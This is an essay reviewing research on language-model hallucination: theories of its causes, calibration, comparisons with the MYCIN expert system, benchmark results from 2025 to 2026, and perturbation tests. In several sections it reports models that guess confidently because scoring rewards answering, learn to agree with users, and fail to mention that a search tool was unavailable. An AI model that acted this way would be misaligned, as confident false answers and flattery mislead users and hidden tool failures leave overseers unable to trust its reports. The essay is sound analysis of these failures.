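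The experiment shows that ordinary scoring puts cautious models at a disadvantage. It doesn't show how much of any existing model's hallucination comes from that scoring, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different rules and compare them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticizes their analysis for not empirically separating the two parts of their theory, a fact the model cannot retrieve and a reward for answering anyway. The paper proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply to each would be different.

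### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a conclusion that sounds much more pessimistic: hallucination cannot be eliminated from language models. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a hypothetical function that gives the true answer to every question. They prove that no language model can learn every such function that a computer could calculate.

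*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short form of the argument. If all possible models and all possible questions are numbered, one can imagine a world in which the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is wrong about at least one question in that world.

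This proof fixes the models first and then constructs the truth to contradict them. It therefore shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, but it leaves open whether some model could be right about the actual one.

Mohsin and colleagues also give an argument about the actual world. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A model that has to answer yes or no must therefore get infinitely many programs wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, somebody could add a table of corrections, and the result would be the algorithm that Turing proved impossible.

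But infinitely many errors can still be very rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up 10 percent of the first hundred whole numbers and only 0.1 percent of the first million. The theorem holds whether a model gets a third of people's questions wrong or one in a billion. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it can explain the trouble people have with language models in practice.

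Xu and colleagues also use a much broader definition than Kalai and colleagues do. They count any answer that differs from the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the true answer is a date. By this standard, the database that declines every question it can't look up hallucinates almost all the time, though by the usual definition it never does. Similarly, a program could run another program for an hour and then report either that the other program stopped or "I don't know". The first program would never make a false claim about whether a program stops, and Turing's proof would still hold.

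*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models cannot fully eliminate their own hallucinations by reasoning and will always need outside help, such as retrieved documents or human intervention. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem is too general to help compare language models with expert systems. It applies to any program a computer can run, including MYCIN, so it cannot explain why some programs make far more errors than others.

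### Signs of ignorance inside the model

A model can give a false answer even when its probabilities show that it lacks the fact. In the example of the woman's birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects complete ignorance, but the software then picks one date and prints it without the probability. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are what one would expect from probabilities spread across dates in this way.

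These probabilities are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. According to Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which shows that post-training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to what it doesn't know.

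Results for GPT-5-mini in the Nature paper allow a rough check on a newer model. When Kalai and colleagues gave it the SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, it answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 percent. When they told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered 21.8 percent correctly and 76.7 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1.5 percent.

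So the model answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by fewer than 6 points, which means it got roughly one in eleven of the additional questions right. It was right on 43 percent of the questions it had originally answered. It had mostly declined questions to which it did not have the answer, so something in the model was tracking whether it had the answer. The tracking was imperfect, since more than half of its original answers were wrong.

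The four larger models showed the same mixture. Telling GPT-5 that it would lose a point for an error raised its net score from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the safeguard, and all four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism behind made-up answers by tracing how internal features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, influence each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress them and the model answers. The model declined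 a question about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, it said that Batkin played chess.

The researchers suspect that some ordinary hallucinations happen this way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model knows little else about the person. Intervening in the model provides stronger evidence than observing a correlation. But the method relies on a simplified substitute for the model and explains the model's behavior on only some prompts, so the finding may not apply to other models or kinds of question.

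Older models that had only been through pretraining did not decline in this way. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, had models complete lists about invented people, such as 25 manga (Japanese comics) by an artist who does not exist. They compared models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but had the same training data. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, about 15 percent of the answers were inventions. In larger ones the figure was over 30 percent. The smaller models more often repeated themselves, a failure that is easier for a reader to notice than an invention. None of the models abstained. A numbered list strongly encourages an answer, but the result is still evidence against the view that size alone cures hallucination.

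*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a similar test of 57 models, including GPT-5, using 200 invented microbe names. The prompt allowed models to answer "NA" for unknown species, and they gave false answers for 0.5 to 92 percent of the names, depending on the model. Because this prompt made it easy to abstain, comparing the two studies cannot show how much models have improved. The wide range suggests, however, that a model's response to a name it has never seen depends heavily on how its developers built and trained it.

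### The same causes in MYCIN

MYCIN also lacked facts, but when no rule matched, it drew no conclusion. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so if it lacks the right answer, the probability goes to other outputs, and after pretraining much of it goes to plausible wrong answers. Developers have to train a language model to withhold an answer, which a rule-based program does automatically when no rule applies.

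The system that Kalai and colleagues describe as free of hallucination, a calculator with a fixed database, is in effect a small expert system. It avoids hallucination because it is narrow. Other theorists whom they cite have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Expert systems avoided making things up by giving no answer outside a narrow range, which left them brittle in McCarthy's sense of being hard to extend, while language models cover a broad range but produce some invalid output.

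The cholera case is much closer to a failure in a language model. MYCIN had no variable for death, so it could not represent the fact that made its advice wrong, just as a trigram model cannot use a "he" or "she" that came more than two words earlier. Statisticians call both of these misspecification, meaning that the right answer lies outside what the model can represent. The skeptics are right that these failures share a cause, but it is less clear how far that cause extends to current language models, because nobody decides in advance what their networks can represent. R1 got around the problem with tokens by writing out the letters, while MYCIN would have needed new variables and rules. Still, nobody can list everything a language model can represent, so some distinctions may be beyond it.

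MYCIN was not under similar pressure to guess, because nobody had a computer adjust its rules automatically to raise a test score. Müller and colleagues mention another cause that applies only to systems trained on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. MYCIN, by contrast, accepted the male patient's amniotic fluid because it had no rule connecting amniotic fluid to a patient's sex.

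The systems differ most in how they handle the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN had no representation of which problems its rules covered. It could detect a word that was missing from its list of organisms, but not an unfamiliar problem. Cholera was on the list and the rules matched, so nothing in the program, including its certainty factors, marked the case as different from one the rules covered properly. Running the consultation again with the same facts would have produced the same advice. A warning that mistakes would be serious could not have made MYCIN's advice more cautious, whereas a sentence about scoring changed the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered from 37 to 98 percent.

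The claim of a common cause is therefore wrong for invented birthdays and similar facts, which come from prediction and from the reward for guessing, but right for some errors of representation. The theory has little bearing on Brachman and Levesque's version, in which the common cause is a lack of common sense. A person with common sense still wouldn't know a stranger's birthday, but they would recognize that they didn't know it.

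### The same confident error

A skeptic can reply that the difference doesn't matter to the user. A doctor who got MYCIN's advice on cholera and someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday both receive a definite answer without a warning, and neither can see whether an error came from a missing variable or from a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right. Müller and colleagues make much the same point about calibration, which is a property of the model's internal probabilities that users can't learn anything from by itself.

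They also asked 193 people to rate chatbots' replies after sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants gave an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether they could verify the sources, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. These ratings are impressions, since nobody established which replies were true. Still, participants rated the presentation of the answers lower than their accuracy, which fits the skeptics' complaint about confident errors.

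The skeptics are right about the harm, because a sign inside the model that it doesn't know something doesn't protect users if it never reaches them. But the cause still matters when fixing the errors. The safeguard in the Nature experiment used only the model's own answers, and it reduced the number of errors in all four models without anyone having to know which facts were missing. Correcting MYCIN's cholera advice required someone to notice first what its rules left out.

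This advantage covers only some hallucinations. Müller and colleagues point out that these checks detect inconsistency, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Someone who knows the right answer or looks it up has to catch those errors, as McCarthy did with MYCIN.

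## Whether hallucination is becoming rarer

The newest language models give far fewer false answers to factual questions than the models of 2025 did. The drop has not been steady. It comes partly from models answering more questions correctly, and partly from some models not answering more of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. Only the second change addresses McCarthy's complaint that expert systems did not recognise their own limitations, and published "hallucination rates" often make it hard to tell the two changes apart.

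### What the percentages count

OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA shows how much the apparent change in hallucination depends on the measure. The first three rows of the table give figures that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
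| Right answers, share of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions, share of all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers, share of the answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers, share of the questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini, but its share of wrong answers was almost two-thirds lower. For someone who has already received an answer, the relevant figure is in the fourth row, which is less favorable to the newer model because more than half of the answers it gave were false.

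OpenAI calls the second row the rate of hallucination. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses "hallucination rate" for the last row, which measures how often a model that doesn't produce the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining or answering in part. o4-mini's hallucination rate is 75 percent by OpenAI's definition and 99 percent by Artificial Analysis's. Below, "hallucination rate" means Artificial Analysis's measure, and OpenAI's is called the share of wrong answers.

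A simple formula connects them:

share of wrong answers = (1 − share of right answers) × hallucination rate

For o4-mini this gives 0.76 × 0.99, or 75 percent, and for gpt-5-thinking-mini 0.78 × 0.33, or 26 percent. The first factor falls when a model answers more questions correctly, and the second falls when it declines more of the questions it can't answer. The first factor was slightly higher for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the whole improvement came from declining more often.

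Five months earlier, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the technical report published with those models, gave o4-mini's results on the same test as 20 percent right and 79 percent wrong. OpenAI notes in the card that it retests updated versions of its models, so scores can move by a few points. Small differences between publications therefore mean little, but the 49-point gap between the two models' rates of wrong answers is far too large to explain this way.

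### When newer models did worse

The clearest evidence against a steady decline comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. GPT-4o answered 30 percent of its questions incorrectly and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, 19 percent, according to *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025). The reasoning model o1 had answered 16 percent incorrectly. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 33 percent for o3, o1's more advanced successor, and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

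| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that OpenAI counted wrong answers as a share of all questions. Its definition is vague, but its results fit this assumption, because the shares of right and wrong answers never add up to more than 100 percent on either of its tests.

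OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. It says that o3 made more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The table is consistent with this. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Its answers were also less dependable, with about 64 percent of them right compared with about 75 percent of o1's.

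OpenAI considered the same effect minor on SimpleQA, where the share of wrong answers rose only from 44 percent for o1 to 51 percent for o3. But o3 answered almost every question, about nine more per hundred than o1, and got only two more right.

OpenAI did not explain why o3 answered more often, and wrote that more research was needed. One possible cause is that most tests reward guessing. Another is that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, does little to reward a model for declining to answer. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

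Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, because OpenAI had shared hardly any details of PersonQA. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. Still, OpenAI had no motive to make its new models look worse, and the rise from 16 to 33 percent contradicts the claim that each generation makes fewer false statements. The result also contradicts a pessimistic reading, because o3 answered more questions correctly than o1. It was less inclined to decline questions, but within months OpenAI had trained a small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, to decline half the questions on a difficult test.

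### A year of results on one test

Tracking a trend requires a test that stays the same while the models change. The best available is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, November 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. It also tried each question on models from many companies and kept the set difficult, so the test's error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

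The models answer from memory, without a search tool, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades the replies, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported the first large improvement soon afterwards. Later standings come from the leaderboard itself, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, as it stood in April 2026 and in September. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the standings at the start of November. Where these sources give only two of the four numbers for a model, the other two can be calculated from the definitions to within a few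 points.

| Date and version | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 85% | 13 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
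| November 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| November 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

At first, OpenAI's models improved by answering more questions correctly. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 percent, but the hallucination rate rose slightly. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate* reports a similar pattern for an intermediate model. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* notes that GPT-5.5 gave "I don't know" as an answer less often than comparable models.

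GPT-6 Astra was an exception to the pattern. It had the highest net score in the September table, 44, but was not among the top three models for right answers, and the third-placed model got 65 percent right. Astra's hallucination rate therefore cannot have been much above 60 percent.

Google's results changed more. Of the questions it didn't get right, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 85 percent wrongly rather than declining. Gemini 4 Carbon, released a year later, did so for 11 percent. The change of benchmark version can't account for much of this drop, because removing questions that a model answers correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many false statements. Most of the gap between Carbon's score of 54 and a perfect score comes from questions it declined, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals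 new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate than Carbon, at 4 percent, although the same article's headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon can't have answered more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have put it among the top three. Claude Opus 5.5 came second to Carbon with 48 points. It answered at most about 66 percent of all the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 18 percent.

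Marcus's worry about published prompts applies to any well-known test, but Artificial Analysis can partly check for the problem because it released only a tenth of its original questions. Models trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, however, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Newer training data can't explain much of the gain either, because fewer than 2 percent of the original questions concern information that first became public in 2025.

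### Documents, conversations and invented references

Hallucination rates are so much lower when a model summarises a supplied document that they should be judged separately. In this task, a hallucination is a statement that the document doesn't support. A test on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, uses about 1,000 public documents. GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5 percent of summaries, GPT-4.5 in 1.2 percent and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting in 0.8 percent, according to *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models*. GPT-4o was wrong on 30 percent of the PersonQA questions, where it had to recall facts rather than take them from a document.

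*GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, a blog post from 2026, gives rates of 3 to 4 percent on tests of faithfulness for two small models, gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. These rates don't show that faithfulness has declined since 2025, because the models are small and the documents may have changed. The post recommends using a test of faithfulness to choose a model for summaries, and a test that allows abstention to choose one for answering from memory.

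OpenAI also measures errors in replies to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* relays the results from a system card:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 30 to 40 percent improvement that the article reports is relative to GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Compared with GPT-5, the number of wrong claims fell by about 27 percent and the number of replies with a major error fell by about 21 percent. Because a reply contains many claims, a model can get 99 percent of claims right and still make a serious mistake in one reply out of seventeen.

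Since then OpenAI has relied more on conversations that users reported for factual errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in such conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant, and 52.5 percent fewer on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts both replies that contain any error and replies that repeat the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

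These conversations favour a new model because they collect the mistakes of older models and leave out subjects on which only the new one goes wrong. Davis had criticised Alexander's retests for a similar reason. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal use. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.1 Terra cut the rate of factual errors on OpenAI's internal tests from 53.6 to 16.7 percent. A similar selection of prompts may explain these figures too, since a starting rate above 50 percent suggests unusually hard prompts.

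Another reversal came at the end of October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Errors rose even though shorter replies contain fewer claims. On a test of health questions, replies were 12 percent shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published the error rates only as a chart, but the increase is clear. It shows that training a model for a better tone can undo part of a gain in accuracy.

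Anthropic's own tests are similarly mixed, showing models that know a moderate amount and often decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports a test of factual questions in many languages. The model answered about a third of the questions correctly and 12.1 percent incorrectly, and said it was unsure about the other 55.2 percent. On questions that assume something false, it rejected the assumption 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made that test harder, so the result can't be compared with those in earlier system cards. In June, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

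The newest models have almost stopped inventing references, once a notorious form of hallucination. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a Nature report on researchers who reran the original prompts from 50 published findings about language model behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after the findings were published. Three had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of whatever users prefer.

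The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and developers could have trained their models on the prompts, which had been public for years. References are also a favourable case, because a program can check whether one exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. More people now use language models, and many use old ones, so the total number of false statements can rise while the rate for the best model falls.

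### Which changes produced the gains

Developers change a model's size, data and training together and rarely publish the details, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much each change contributed to the improvement. They can still divide the improvement roughly using the two factors in the formula.

Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues found a clear relationship between the number of parameters and the share of right answers among models whose parameters are public. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports the same pattern in the company's small and large models. Grok 4 gave the most right answers when AA-Omniscience launched, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this was because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

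Larger models are not more reliable at declining questions they can't answer. Jackson and colleagues found no consistent fall in the hallucination rate as models grew. This agrees with Ivgi and colleagues, who saw more inventions in larger models that had only been through pretraining. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) quoted a rate of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28 percent for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1 percent, belonged to a model with about one billion parameters. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and a model that small can answer few questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore an achievement only if the model also gets many questions right, as Gemini 4 Carbon does.

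A model that knows more has a harder time deciding whether to decline a question, as in OpenAI's example of the question in Māori. Models can therefore get somewhat better at recognising their limits while the hallucination rate stays the same, because the questions that remain are more confusing.

Reasoning has had inconsistent effects. Intermediate steps can help a model with tasks such as counting letters, but not by supplying a date it doesn't know. OpenAI found in 2024 that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more SimpleQA questions than the corresponding models without reasoning, and suggested that they used the extra computation to recognise what they didn't know. But o3, a later and more capable reasoning model, declined far fewer than o1. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent on AA-Omniscience even at its high reasoning setting. Astra's improvement was greatest at the lowest reasoning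 settings, so longer reasoning can't be the main cause.

Training to abstain best explains the sharpest drops in hallucination. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstentions rose from 1 to 52 percent while the share of right answers stayed the same, which wouldn't happen if the newer model simply knew more or reasoned better. Training to abstain probably also explains the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, although Carbon also gets more questions right. Part of the effect doesn't require training. Blake cites a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9 percent.

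Search lets a model look up facts it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models answer nearly every SimpleQA question correctly. The models tested from memory scored far lower, so search probably accounts for most of the difference. In the First Page Sage study, web search combined with longer reasoning lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6 percent. Results obtained with search don't fairly measure progress in the model itself, because an old model with a good search engine may beat a new one without it.

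Search also introduces errors. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right and mostly did not repeat well-known falsehoods. But several gave the allowance for asylum seekers from before it changed in June 2025. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once wrongly gave 12,210. Its sources and subtraction were correct, but it had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, so the figure still included the arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, outdated or about something that had not happened yet.

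A model with a search tool must also report when the tool fails. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention the problem about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Larger networks and more text have widened the scope of language models, but the models' improvement in recognising their limits has come mostly from other training. There is better support for the broader claim that scaling and other training together reduce hallucination. Each correction to XCON concerned a particular rule, whereas a model trained to decline does so on thousands of questions its developers have never seen. But how often it declines depends on what developers choose to reward, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, to about two-thirds of the questions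 it doesn't get right.

### Do people make things up more often?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that models may hallucinate less than people. The claim was probably false for obscure facts at the time. Someone who has never studied fuels will most likely say they don't know the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton. A person who gave that answer to all 6,000 questions on AA-Omniscience would have had a net score of zero, which was higher than the scores of 33 of the first 36 models. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was giving about thirteen right answers for every wrong one on a test that no single person could pass, since each question needs an expert in its field.

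Amodei may have had everyday conversation in mind, where people misremember names, dates and what they read last week. His claim is more plausible there, but the published tests don't settle it. They rarely include people, and those that do don't measure how often people confidently assert falsehoods. For example, Artificial Analysis quotes scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates get 65 percent right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34 percent. An expert can get one of these questions wrong by guessing between two answers, without confidently asserting anything false.

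A fair baseline would give people and models the same questions, the same permission to decline, the same stated penalty for a wrong answer and the same access to search. It would also have to set a time limit for the people. The result could depend on which people were chosen. A lawyer would beat many models on the Privy Council case but know nothing about coal coke, while a person chosen at random would decline both questions. For conversation, graders would have to count the false claims in people's replies, as OpenAI does for its models. They would also have to record how confidently each person made them, because someone who says "I think it was in June" has signalled doubt.

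The 1979 blind evaluation of MYCIN, in which the program and the specialists worked from the same cases, met several of these conditions. Nobody seems to have tested a language model's hallucinations against people's as carefully, though such a study would cost far less than training the model.

Even a fair average could mislead, because people and models make mistakes on different questions. On 15 September 2026, Full Fact received an answer from DeepSeek that named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had taken over. Hardly anyone in Britain would have made that mistake, although most would have had to look up the asylum allowance. A model could make fewer false statements than a person overall and still make some that a person in the same job never would, as MYCIN did when it prescribed for cholera.

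## Small changes to familiar problems

Nobody can list everything a language model covers, so researchers look for the limits of its scope with perturbation tests, which slightly alter problems the model can solve. If its scope ended abruptly, as an expert system's does, its accuracy would drop sharply once a change took a problem outside that scope.

Several well-known experiments from 2023 and 2024 found large drops in accuracy after small changes to familiar problems. Newer tests suggest that the best models of 2026 can handle most changes of wording, names and numbers. Models have more trouble when a change makes the usual method fail or removes the phrasing that marks a problem as a textbook one.

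### Ciphers with improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". The method is the same for both, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher. Given the same sentence in the rare cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

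The probability of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages when the solution was a probable sequence of words, and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97 percent for probable answers and 53 percent for improbable ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. A conventional program for any of these tasks would do equally well on both versions.

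These figures are now out of date. A year later the same team repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Earlier models had been much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1-preview scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters.

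With scores that high, the test could no longer reveal a weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists to sort in which every word began with the letter *i*, so that it had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was a probable sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 when the message was improbable. Reasoning had narrowed the gap between common and rare tasks, but the gap still appeared on harder items.

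o1 remained more clearly sensitive to the answer's probability. It decoded 92 percent of the ciphers with the most probable solutions and 47 percent of those with the least probable. It also tended to write more intermediate steps when the answer was improbable, which suggests the extra computation partly made up for the difficulty.

o1's accuracy fell gradually from 92 to 47 percent as the answers became less like ordinary text, with no obvious point at which it stopped being dependable. MYCIN had a sharper limit, since an organism was either on its list or not.

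### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 primary-school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in the blanks produced 50 new versions of each problem that needed the same steps as the original. A harder set added two conditions to each problem, such as a lower telephone rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills.

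The best-known set of problems in "GSM-Symbolic" includes added remarks that contain a number but have no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88, or 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the small model Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

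| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that these models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The evidence in their table is stronger for some changes than for others. New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy, while adding an irrelevant remark greatly reduced every model's accuracy. Some of these remarks misled even o1-preview. When a problem mentioned that prices had been 10 percent lower last year, it took 10 percent off today's prices and gave a total of $261.90 instead of $291.

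The evidence that new names and numbers lower scores has weakened. The original study's significance test treated each model's score on the 100 unaltered problems as exact. Critics objected that those problems are also only a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the test the critics prefer. Their table also lists Gemma-7b at 25.6 percent on the altered problems both with and without instruction training, although the two versions scored 33 and 50 percent on the unaltered ones. Several other pairs also have identical scores on the altered problems, so a copying mistake seems likely, and some of the reported changes may not be real.

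In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran this part of the study on 20 of the open models. A model that finds a problem hard will probably find most of its variants hard too, so 50 versions of one problem are not independent pieces of evidence. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Under this analysis, only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change.

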